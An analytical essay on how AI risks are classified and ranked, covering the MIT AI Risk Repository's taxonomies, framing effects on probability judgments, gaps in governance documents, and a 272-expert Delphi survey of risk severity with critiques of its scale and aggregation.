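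The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) records the addition of 13 frameworks in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025. The last nine added about 200 risks but no new subdomain. This may be because the categories now cover the subject well, or because coders can nearly always fit a new risk into the nearest existing category.

In the April 2025 version, coders placed 1,409 of the 1,612 risks in a domain. The table gives each domain's share of those 1,409.

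| Domain | Subdomains | Example of a subdomain | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Exposure to toxic content | 15% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 12% |
| Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading information | 4% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 16% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Loss of human agency and autonomy | 7% |
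| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6 | Power centralization | 19% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Lack of capability or robustness | 26% |

Many risks belong in more than one domain. AI-generated disinformation, for example, is both misinformation and malicious use. Slattery and colleagues put each of these risks in the single most relevant category. No risk is counted twice as a result, but somebody who searches the Misinformation domain will miss the disinformation that coders put under malicious use. They left 203 of the 1,612 risks, about 13 percent, out of every domain, in some cases because the source gave too little detail or because the entry wasn't really a risk.

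The shares don't measure how likely or severe the risks are. A later survey of 272 experts tried to estimate both. The shares are also a poor guide to how many people worry about a risk, because one document can split a topic into many entries. Toxic content appears in 33 percent of the documents and makes up 8 percent of the risks. The economic and cultural devaluation of human effort appears in 35 percent of the documents but makes up only 2 percent of the risks. Some frameworks probably list hate speech, profanity and dangerous advice separately but list the devaluation of human work only once.

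Comparing the Repository with incident records raises a similar problem. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) found that researchers concentrate on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together account for fewer than 15 percent of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. This mismatch is weak evidence about whether researchers worry about the wrong things, because a database that requires an event for each entry would contain few of these harms even if they were common.

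### A fraud and a loss of trust

The Repository has a second set of categories, the Causal Taxonomy, which Slattery and colleagues adapted from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 list of ways in which AI could become dangerous. Coders answer three questions about each risk:

- **Entity:** Does a decision or action by a human cause the risk, or one by an AI system?
- **Intent:** Is the risk an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional)?
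- **Timing:** Does the risk occur before or after deployment, when people start using the system?

Coders can also answer "Other" to each question if a risk fits both options, fits neither or is described too vaguely to classify. Coders follow the wording of the source. If a document says that "the model generates" stereotypes, they record the AI as the cause, even if its writers would ultimately blame the developers.

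The table lists a discrete risk, a fraudster cloning an executive's voice to steal from a company, next to a diffuse one, the decline in trust in the news. The AI Incident Database would file that decline only as an issue.

| | Voice-cloning fraud | Falling trust in the news |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Malicious actors and misuse | Misinformation, or malicious actors and misuse |
| Subdomain | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality, or disinformation at scale |
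| Entity | Human | Human, AI or Other |
| Intent | Intentional | Unintentional or Other |
| Timing | Post-deployment | Post-deployment |

The fraud is easy to place. In 75 percent of the entries in its subdomain, coders recorded a human acting intentionally.

The decline in trust is hard to assign even to a domain. It belongs under malicious use if the main cause is deliberate fakes, and under misinformation if the main cause is chatbots' mistakes. The subdomain whose name fits best, on the loss of "consensus reality", is defined narrowly as personalised misinformation that traps people in "filter bubbles". Somebody who stops believing real videos because he has heard about fake ones isn't in a filter bubble. A coder would probably still put the decline in that subdomain, since no other is closer.

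The question about entity has several correct answers, since people make fakes, chatbots make mistakes, and recommendation systems spread both. Intent is also hard to classify. A forger who fakes a politician's speech may want to swing a vote without wanting people to distrust the news in general, so the decline in trust is an unintended result of an intentional fake.

The coding shows the same difficulty. The subdomain on consensus reality has only about 18 entries. Coders listed the cause as AI in 44 percent of them, humans in 28 percent and "Other" in 28 percent, and they chose "Other" for intent in half. For loss of human agency and autonomy, they chose "Other" for both cause and intent in 32 percent of entries, compared with 9 percent for fraud. Some of these "Other" codes are due to vague writing, which is common in discussions of large social changes.

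Clearer writing would not solve the problem for structural risks, which by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test would stay about the same if any one agent behaved differently. Suppose 1,000 benefits offices each stop checking software's decisions by hand to save money, until no official anywhere knows how to check one. "Human" correctly answers the question about entity, but no one person could have prevented the loss by behaving better. The question about intent assumes that someone was pursuing a goal and either expected the outcome or didn't, but here each of the 1,000 managers pursued a separate small goal and expected only the savings.

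An outcome can also be expected without being wanted. Developers know that data centres use a lot of electricity, so the resulting emissions are intentional if "intentional" is read literally as "expected". But coders recorded 69 percent of the environmental risks as unintentional and 10 percent as intentional, presumably because the sources described them as side effects.

An early draft of the Causal Taxonomy had an "environmental" option for risks that occur without an intentional actor, which would have suited many structural risks. The team later simplified each question to two main answers and "Other", so structural risks now share the "Other" category with risks whose descriptions are unclear.

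Some diffuse risks do fit the repository's categories. Coders named humans as the cause in 72 percent of the entries on the centralization of power, probably because the companies and governments that gain the power are easy to identify. The same entries are split on intent, with 38 percent coded as intentional, 28 percent as unintentional and 34 percent as "Other".

### Many categories or few

Narrow categories make risks easier to test for. "AI threatens privacy" is too broad to check, but a developer can check whether a language model repeats personal data from its training text, for example by planting a made-up phone number in the text and seeing if the model ever produces it. The narrow description also makes it easier to see who should act (the developer) and what to do (remove personal data before training).

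Even when a task has an obvious owner, the owner may not do it. Rao and colleagues examined model cards on the website Hugging Face, which are documents where developers describe their AI models. Of the 64,116 cards with a section on risks, about 85 percent had no substantive information in it. Most of those developers had left the template's request for details in place.

Narrow categories are worse at showing a shared cause. Suppose AI companies cut corners to release products before their rivals. One skips reliability tests, another collects data without permission, and a third ignores a security flaw. Because the Repository places each risk in its single most relevant category, these risks would go into three subdomains in two domains. The Repository has a subdomain for competitive dynamics, but it contains only 1 percent of the risks, so a reader who looked only there would badly underestimate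 how many risks competition contributes to.

Grey and Segerie, who use only three classes (misuse, misalignment and systemic risks), treat races between developers differently. They place these races outside the classes as a "risk amplifier", because racing can make every kind of risk more likely or more severe. Their systemic class groups mass unemployment, concentration of power and dependence on AI, which makes it easy to ask whether one worsens another, for instance whether people who lose their income also lose political influence.

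Nobody can measure so broad a class or take charge of it as a whole. A labour ministry can track unemployment and a competition regulator can track market shares, but nobody can track "systemic risk" with a single number. Grey and Segerie point out that responsibility for these risks is spread over so many actors that ordinary accountability breaks down. They also admit that most real risks combine their three classes.

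At the other extreme, *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) divides harm into 66 types in 11 categories. This helps classify some slow harms. For example, the taxonomy has a separate type for "collapse of epistemic trust", which fits the decline in trust in the news better than anything in the Repository.

Khan and Prithula designed the types to be mutually exclusive, but several overlap. "Workforce and employment harm" is in the category for economic and corporate harm, while "job loss and economic insecurity" is in the one for financial and occupational harm. Fraud and political oppression also appear twice. These overlaps arise because the classification first separates harm to individuals from harm to organisations, societies and other systems. That distinction is sensible and much like Smuha's between individual and societal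 harm, but one wave of redundancies would cause both kinds.

Khan and Prithula checked each of their 11 categories by asking whether removing it would leave some harms impossible to express. All 11 passed. This is a good test of whether each category is needed, but it can't rule out harms that fit more than one category.

The number of possible overlaps grows much faster than the number of classes. With n classes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and coders might disagree about the boundary between the classes in any pair.

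| Scheme | Classes | Pairs | Voice-cloning fraud | Falling trust in the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey and Segerie | 3 | 3 | Misuse | Systemic |
| Slattery and colleagues | 24 | 276 | One subdomain | Two plausible subdomains |
| Khan and Prithula | 66 | 2,145 | Two types of fraud | "Collapse of epistemic trust" or "truth and knowledge manipulation" |

Few people would confuse the two categories in most of these pairs, such as water shortages and defamation. But overlap causes disagreement even with only seven classes. When Rao and colleagues had a language model sort an earlier version of the Repository into its seven domains, it matched the human coding 83 percent of the time. They examined the mismatches and concluded that many weren't mistakes, because the risks belonged in both domains. If the same two codings had included subdomains, agreement on those could not have been higher,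 since coders who agree on a subdomain must also agree on its domain.

A taxonomy with two levels avoids some of this trade-off. A regulator can use the Repository's subdomains to assign work and its domains to look for connections. The Repository's editors could also give a risk several labels. A search for competitive dynamics would then find the skipped reliability tests, although the domains' shares would add up to more than 100 percent.

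Adding more questions also leaves fewer risks in each group. The Causal Taxonomy has 27 possible combinations of answers, which makes 648 cells when combined with the 24 subdomains. If the 1,409 risks that coders assigned to a domain were spread evenly, each cell would hold about two. Patterns in such small groups can easily come from chance differences in wording.

### How splitting a risk changes its probability

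Dividing a risk differently can also change how likely people think it is, even when they have the same evidence. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this with a car that fails to start in *Fault Trees* (2012), a reprint of a 1978 paper. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches. The full tree had seven: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

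One group saw the full tree and, on average, put about 39 failures under the starting system, ignition and vandalism combined, and 8 under "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without those three branches. They should have put about 47 failures under "all other problems", but they put 14 there and spread the other 33 among the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics did better, but still raised "all other problems" only about half as much as they should have.

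*Fault trees* reports experiments in which adding more description to the tree had only small effects, but people gave a branch more importance when it was shown as two separate branches. A taxonomy's headings may therefore influence people more than the text beneath them.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the missing failures. People may find it hard to think of causes they can't see (availability), they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they may trust that the tree's author included everything important (credibility). The results suggested that availability is a broad threat to estimates of this kind and that ambiguity sometimes adds to it. If the same applies to AI, an "other risks" category will do little to make readers account for a slow harm that the list omits.

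In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such effects in *Support Theory*. They argued that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event itself. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose someone splits A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, that can't both happen and together cover exactly the same cases as A. Tversky and Koehler's central claim is that s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the familiar ones more vivid.

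In one of their experiments, students estimated that 58 percent of US deaths were due to natural causes. Others gave separate estimates of 22 percent for heart disease, 18 percent for cancer and 33 percent for other natural causes, a total of 73 percent. The true figure was about 92 percent, so splitting the category made the estimate more accurate. For unnatural causes, splitting made it less accurate, raising it from 32 to 53 percent when the true figure was about 8 percent. A finer list makes people think of more possibilities, but it doesn't reliably make their estimates more accurate.

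The same arithmetic applies to an AI risk. A panel might be judging whether AI will seriously damage public trust in the news within ten years. In the panel's minds, serious damage has a support of 30 and no serious damage has a support of 70. A second panel with the same knowledge considers three versions of the damage, divided by main cause: deliberate fakes (support 20), chatbots' mistakes (15) and personalised feeds (10).

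- **As one risk:** 30 / (30 + 70) = 30 percent.
- **As three risks:** (20 + 15 + 10) / (20 + 15 + 10 + 70) = 39 percent, made up of 17, 13 and 9 percent.

Each part seems less likely than the whole did, but their total is 9 points higher. The support values are invented, and only the direction of the change comes from the theory. The example also assumes a single main cause. When risks overlap, their probabilities can correctly add up to more than the chance that at least one happens. If two harms always occur together and each has a 20 percent chance, their probabilities add up to 40 percent, but the chance of any harm is still 20 percent.

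Later research found that people are also drawn towards giving every option on a list the same probability. This is called partition dependence, because the result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked people about the weather in two ways. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two options, yes and no, and an equal split gives Sunday a probability of 1/2. Asking which day will be hottest, and how likely it is to be Sunday, suggests seven options, and an equal split gives Sunday 1/7. People's answers moved towards the fraction the wording suggested.

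Suppose the panel believes that the chance of serious damage to trust is 30 percent, but in answering it gives one-quarter weight to an equal split among the options listed. With two options, damage or no damage, it will answer 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 30 = 35 percent. With three kinds of damage and one option for no damage, the equal split puts 75 percent on damage, and the panel's total for damage rises to about 41 percent.

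How finely the Repository divides risks could affect how a committee uses it. If the committee divided its attention equally among the seven domains, each would get about 14 percent. If it did so among the 24 subdomains, Misinformation, with two subdomains, would get 8 percent, while socioeconomic and environmental harms, with six, would get 25 percent. Finer division would therefore give some diffuse harms more attention and others less, regardless of how severe they are. A committee can check for this effect by asking one group to rate a whole risk and another to rate its parts.

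### The risks that governance documents leave out

Narrow categories are useful for finding gaps in the rules. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The MIT AI Governance Map* applies the 24 subdomains to more than 1,000 laws, regulations, standards and similar documents, as they stood on 23 March 2026. The documents come from an archive that CSET maintains. A language model rates how well each document covers each subdomain. An earlier round covered about 950 documents. For that round, the team compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

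The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the documents most often cover security vulnerabilities, governance failure, robustness, privacy and transparency. The table lists the five subdomains they cover least and the share of the Repository's own sources that discuss each one.

| Least-covered subdomain in governance documents | Share of the Repository's sources that discuss it |
|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 3% |
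| Multi-agent risks | 5% |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 35% |
| Power centralization | 41% |
| Environmental harm | 38% |

The first two are rare in both the Repository's sources and the rules, so lawmakers may be neglecting them because few people have raised them. That doesn't explain the neglect of the other three, which are all mostly diffuse harms. More than a third of the sources discuss each of them, but the rules rarely cover them.

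All three subdomains belong to the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harms, which also contains governance failure, one of the best-covered subdomains. A coarser scheme with only the seven domains might have hidden this gap by showing the whole domain as well covered.

The high score for governance failure is doubtful. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned that the model had applied the category incorrectly. The model also tends to score coverage too high where there is little, especially in documents that use a lot of governance language, so its low scores are probably more reliable than its high ones.

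A smaller study found a similar pattern. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 governance instruments on 29 types of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average was 0.64, and the instruments left economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. Only one person did the scoring, but the study used a different list of risks.

Neither result shows that the law ignores these harms. Most of the documents in CSET's archive are American, many are only proposals, and the archive includes only documents that directly address AI. Even without mentioning AI, a competition law can stop a merger between AI companies, and an emissions limit can apply to a data centre's gas turbines.

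## Ranking slow and sudden risks on one scale: the MIT survey of 272 experts

The MIT AI Risk Repository lists risks without ranking them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the severity of the repository's 24 subdomains on a single scale. The resulting ranking includes both sudden risks, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, and slow ones, such as a rise in inequality.

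The team used the Delphi method, a form of repeated anonymous polling. In each round the experts give ratings and reasons, and before the next round they see how the others answered and can change their minds. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with a famous colleague, and the repeated rounds let people who misread a definition correct themselves. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all three. The team published the results in June 2026.

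### How the experts scored a risk

To qualify, an expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they also make cost-effective efforts to address those risks. All 272 experts then chose up to three risks that concerned them most, which could include risks outside their own field.

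Saeri and colleagues adapted the five levels from CSET's harm framework and Mylius's severity scale. The full scale covers ten kinds of harm, and the table shows three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations, such as slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
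| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, undermining of institutions |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

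Authoritarian lock-in means a regime that nobody can remove. A harm counts as catastrophic if it reaches the threshold in any one column, so it can be catastrophic without killing anyone.

The team summarised each risk in two ways. One is the average probability that experts gave to the catastrophic level. The other is mean severity, which multiplies each level's number by its probability and adds up the results. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example with probabilities of 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 percent for levels 1 to 5:

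0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

This calculation assumes that the levels are evenly spaced, but the financial thresholds rise at least a hundredfold with each level. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, and another has a 50 percent chance of negligible harm and a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. Both have a mean severity of 3. If the harm is financial, the first risk costs at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion, which is at least 500 times as much. Mean severity is a poor guide to expected losses, though it shows whether experts thought a risk was generally serious.

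### What they found

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
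| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The order within the top five is barely informative, because the highest and lowest means differ by 0.05 points and all five confidence intervals for catastrophe overlap.

Mean severity and probability of catastrophe are easy to confuse. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the top five risks by mean severity as the ones that stood out for their probability of catastrophe. Its list included false information, but experts gave a higher probability of catastrophe, about 17 percent, to AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade-press article, gives the same figure for environmental harm. Axios also described the leading risk as harm that "could kill millions", although a $100 billion loss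 with no deaths would also count as catastrophic.

Experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5 percent, and five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities (12 percent), cyberattacks and weapons (12 percent), environmental harm (12 percent), inequality and unemployment (11 percent), and power centralization (11 percent). The last three are mostly slow.

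Some slow risks appear harder to fix than sudden ones, but not all. The probability for dangerous capabilities fell by about 44 percent of its original value, compared with about 39 percent for power centralization and 29 percent for environmental harm. The probability for competitive dynamics, which also stems from incentives and has no single culprit, fell from 16.6 to 7 percent, a larger proportional drop than any of these. One expert thought the race between AI developers would be fairly easy to slow down, for example if developers formed a mutual insurance company and policed one another through it.

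The wording of the scenario may also have made some slow risks look harder to reduce than they are. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept it brief and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert who rated power centralization assumed that pragmatic mitigations "target safety, not competition", and so expected them to do little about monopolies. An expert who imagined strict competition law might have expected much more. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* makes the related point that problems of this kind may need competition policy and labour protections as well as guardrails on AI models.

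The experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable to the risks, and the developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsible for addressing them. But not all of them agreed that developers are among the most responsible for slow harms. One argued that a company that makes chatbots is no more responsible for call-centre workers than a maker of solar cells is for coal miners, and that the call-centre companies that replace these workers should look after them. This is the problem of many contributors again, but here the experts disagreed about what each contributor owes, not what each one did.

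### Deaths, dollars and democracy

Ranking different harms on one scale requires deciding how many deaths are as bad as the loss of a democracy. Some of the equivalences in the survey's scale are strange. It rates election interference as "minor", level with a $10,000 loss, and an authoritarian takeover as "severe", level with a $100 million loss. Many companies have lost $100 million in a bad quarter, and few people would consider that as bad as a dictatorship.

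Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, the scale could badly understate the importance of slow political risks. Suppose every power-centralization catastrophe were a lock-in as bad as 100 million deaths, and every catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks killed one million people. The 18 percent chance of the first would be equivalent to 18 million expected deaths, while the 21 percent chance of the second would amount to only 210,000. This exaggerates the difference, because a weapon could kill far more than a million people and power can become very concentrated without any lock-in. But the scale has no level above catastrophic, so it can't show which risk has the worse extremes.

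The thresholds for deaths and money don't match well either. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which works out to $100,000 per death. US regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million. At $10 million per death, $100 billion would be equivalent to 10,000 deaths, so the scale sets a much lower threshold for financial catastrophes than for deadly ones.

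On balance, this favors diffuse harms. Unlike the imaginary register, which required a loss of at least $100 per victim, the Delphi scale has no minimum. If each of the world's roughly eight billion people lost $12.50, the total of about $100 billion would count as a catastrophe, even though the loss would barely affect most people's lives.

One expert pointed out that the financial thresholds are low when applied to unemployment. If 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each are out of work for a year, they lose $10 million, which is already "substantial" harm. A million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion in a year, which is "catastrophic". The expert called the question "severely flawed", because both could happen in a society that was flourishing overall.

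The scale also has a gap between the severe and catastrophic levels, and the same expert asked which to choose for a loss of $50 billion. The gap appeared when the team raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot with six experts, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Adding a sixth level would have closed the gap, but the team thought it would make the survey harder to answer without making it much more precise.

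The researchers argue that comparing many kinds of harm requires some rubric, and that settling the right equivalences would take a Delphi study of its own. This is fair, since a committee with one budget for cyberattacks and unemployment must compare them somehow, and without a scale it would do so less openly. But the argument only justifies using the scores to separate very serious risks from much less serious ones, not treating a percentage point of one catastrophe as equal to a percentage point of another.

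### How much of the harm is due to AI

The unemployment example also raises the question of whether to count all the harm that involves AI or only the harm that AI adds. One expert illustrated this with the kidney formula that CSET left out of its harm data. If the formula leads to dozens or hundreds of deaths a year, the expert asked, should the survey count all of them, or compare them with what would happen under the most plausible alternative, such as an expensive blood test that many of the same patients couldn't get?

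A reader of *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a forum post announcing the study, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every cause of harm and not just AI. The reader suggested that if they would barely change, AI may not have increased the risks but simply become part of nearly everything relevant to those risks.

Whether experts count all harm involving AI or only the harm it adds matters most for slow harms. Suppose online fraud would cost $90 billion over five years without AI and costs $110 billion with it. If most fraudsters use AI, an expert who counts all fraud that uses it could reach the catastrophic threshold, while one who counts only the increase gets $20 billion. The survey's definitions don't settle which to count, and experts seem to have answered differently. One wrote that scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold, and another that environmental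 damage was already severe and AI adds a significant portion to it. The averages may therefore mix estimates of total harm with estimates of added harm.

### A race between developers

Competitive dynamics is one of the top five risks, but a race between AI developers harms people only through the unsafe systems that companies release to keep up.

Some experts attributed the later harm to the race. One put no probability on competition causing only minor harm, because chatbots had already contributed to suicides, which the expert blamed partly on pressure to keep users engaged. An expert assessing governance failure similarly reasoned that weak rules cause racing and unsafe deployment, and put the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent. Another did the opposite for lack of transparency, giving it a low chance of causing harm because other risks on the list already covered its consequences.

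Two experts who agree completely about what will happen will give different scores if they use different rules for assigning harm to risks. For example, a company rushes out a model with poor security, and criminals use it to shut down several countries' power grids. An expert could count the blackout under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks, security vulnerabilities or governance failure, or under all five.

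Saeri and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the 24 categories are mutually exclusive. In their supplementary material, they write that the categories were meant to be, and that this was important because experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks. They give a more accurate description in a note to the main paper, where they write that dangerous capabilities and weapons overlap in practice and that Slattery and colleagues did not treat the categories as exclusive.

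A cause can still deserve high priority. Slowing the race might reduce several harms at once, which could make it a better use of money than dealing with any one of them. To find out, the survey's experts would have to estimate how much the other 23 risks would fall if competition eased. A severity score for the race itself doesn't measure this, so ranking the race beside the harms it might cause is misleading. Grey and Segerie avoid the problem by treating races as an amplifier of other risks.

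### Why overreliance ranked 8th and 20th

Overreliance on AI includes trusting it too much, becoming emotionally dependent on it or using it where it isn't safe. It ranked 8th among the experts' top concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have picked risks outside their own field because those risks were prominent, or may have worried about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

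The second explanation is plausible because none of the ten kinds of harm covers loneliness, dependence or lost skills. An expert who worries about these has to convert them into something the scale does cover. One did this by pointing to lawyers who filed briefs with invented cases, which could easily cost $10,000 each. Another chose overreliance as a top concern because it gradually wears away people's judgement and "evolves silently" until it is very hard to reverse, but the scale has no obvious place for that argument.

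A less troubling explanation is that overreliance may be common but fairly mild, so many people worry about it but few expect it to kill a million people. The two rankings also come from different groups, because only the 111 experts who claimed expertise in overreliance rated its severity, while all 272 could choose it as a concern. The data are public, so a researcher could compare the concerns of those 111 with their severity ratings. If the gap remained, the difference between the groups couldn't be the cause. A better test would be to add a column for dependence and ask the same people again.

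The scale leaves out AI welfare completely, so Saeri and colleagues told experts to use the column on human and civil rights and adjust it for AI systems. Because many found this difficult, the researchers left the AI welfare ratings out of their main figures and warned readers not to take the low scores as a sign that the risk was unimportant. They give a similar warning about harm to animals but not about overreliance, where a milder one would be reasonable.

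### What five years leaves out

The team chose a five-year horizon so that experts could base their answers on current trends while still allowing for big changes in AI. Longer periods would have added much more uncertainty. But five years can end before a slow harm becomes large.

Suppose AI causes $1 billion of a certain kind of damage in the first year, and the annual damage doubles every year. The total after five years is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = $31 billion, which falls in the gap below the catastrophic level. After seven years the total is $127 billion, which is catastrophic. The survey's results would not show this catastrophe, even if every expert predicted it correctly.

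It could also miss a harm that becomes unavoidable before 2030 but happens later. One expert was most concerned about people losing control over important decisions, partly because the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes might all come within the five years. Another expected catastrophic decisions about AI welfare in the 2030s, which would count as zero.

The five-year horizon doesn't seem to have kept slow risks in general from scoring high, since power centralization was in the top five and three slow risks were among the five that stayed above 10 percent. One reason may be that some experts added up harm over the whole period. Several comments put the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion divided by five. On that reading, a steady loss can qualify without any single disaster. Axios, however, described a catastrophic outcome as "an event", and an expert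 who read the question that way would probably have scored slow harms lower.

Saeri and colleagues concede that experts may find the severity thresholds easier to imagine for security risks than for gradual social and economic change, and that this could systematically affect the estimates, though they don't say by how much. A future survey could ask for two figures: the harm by 2030, and the harm after 2030 that people could no longer prevent by then. The second figure would be less certain, but omitting it has the same effect as estimating that harm at zero.

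### Why the probabilities can't be added

If the 18 risks with at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be at most 0.9 to the 18th power, or about 15 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe would therefore be at least about 85 percent. Simply adding the probabilities would give an impossible total of at least 180 percent.

But the risks aren't independent. The blackout in the earlier example could count under five of them. If all 18 were different names for the same catastrophe, the chance of at least one would still be 10 percent. If they formed three independent groups of six, and the six in each group always happened together, the chance would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent.

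| How the 18 risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All independent | 85% |
| Three independent groups of six | 27% |
| All the same catastrophe | 10% |

These figures assume exactly 10 percent for each risk. Experts gave dangerous capabilities 21.5 percent, so the real ratings imply a combined probability of at least that much for the whole list. The ratings can't show where it falls between 21.5 percent and near certainty, because nobody asked the experts how the risks were related. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers themselves warn against combining the probabilities into one figure.

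Even the separate probabilities may be too high. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and each rated only the areas they specialised in. Earlier forecasting tournaments gave a 0.01 to 0.35 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths, so the figures are hard to compare. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms, which means that a risk rated at 20 percent in the survey could be as low as 2 percent on a platform.

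MIT Sloan quotes Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, as saying that the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider risks of this size intolerable. That comparison is a reasonable cause for concern if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but it is less convincing if the catastrophe is a $100 billion loss spread across the world over five years, which is well under 0.1 percent of world output in that period.

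### Choosing risks without a score

Other expert bodies choose which risks to cover by discussing the evidence, without rating them on a common scale. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its list of systemic risks changed considerably between 2025 and 2026.

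| Systemic risk | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Labour market | Yes | Yes |
| Gap between countries in AI research | Yes | No |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Yes | No |
| Environment | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | No |
| Copyright | Yes | No |
| Human autonomy | No | Yes |

Much of this change comes from the 2026 edition's narrower focus on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities. The missing entries therefore don't mean that data centres or monopolies were judged less harmful than before. Still, a policymaker who used only the newer list could miss environmental harm and the concentration of power, which the Delphi panel thought would remain serious even after mitigation.

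The reverse is true of human autonomy, a heading under which the 2026 edition discusses people who lose the habit of critical thinking, trust automated answers too readily or become attached to AI companions. The Delphi study defines overreliance in similar terms, and it ranked 20th of 24 by severity. A written assessment can describe a harm like this without converting it into deaths or dollars, but readers can't recalculate the list with different priorities, as they can with a set of scores.

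A preliminary report published in July 2026 by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the main drivers of harm are decisions about design and deployment, including how systems target people and amplify content, "not individual outputs". Salvaggio (2026) quotes this finding in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* and considers it sensible. It supports looking beyond single incidents.

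Salvaggio objects that the rest of the report undermines this finding. The panel defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention the people who design them or set their objectives. The OECD's 2019 definition did refer to "human-defined objectives". Salvaggio fears that policymakers who adopt the panel's wording will overlook the developers' responsibility.

This objection relies heavily on a definition. A dictionary can define a car without mentioning its manufacturer, and courts still hold manufacturers liable for bad brakes. But the wording could matter more for diffuse harms, because there is no single event, like a crash, that would prompt an investigator to look for whoever made the decision.

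### Who decides what counts as a risk

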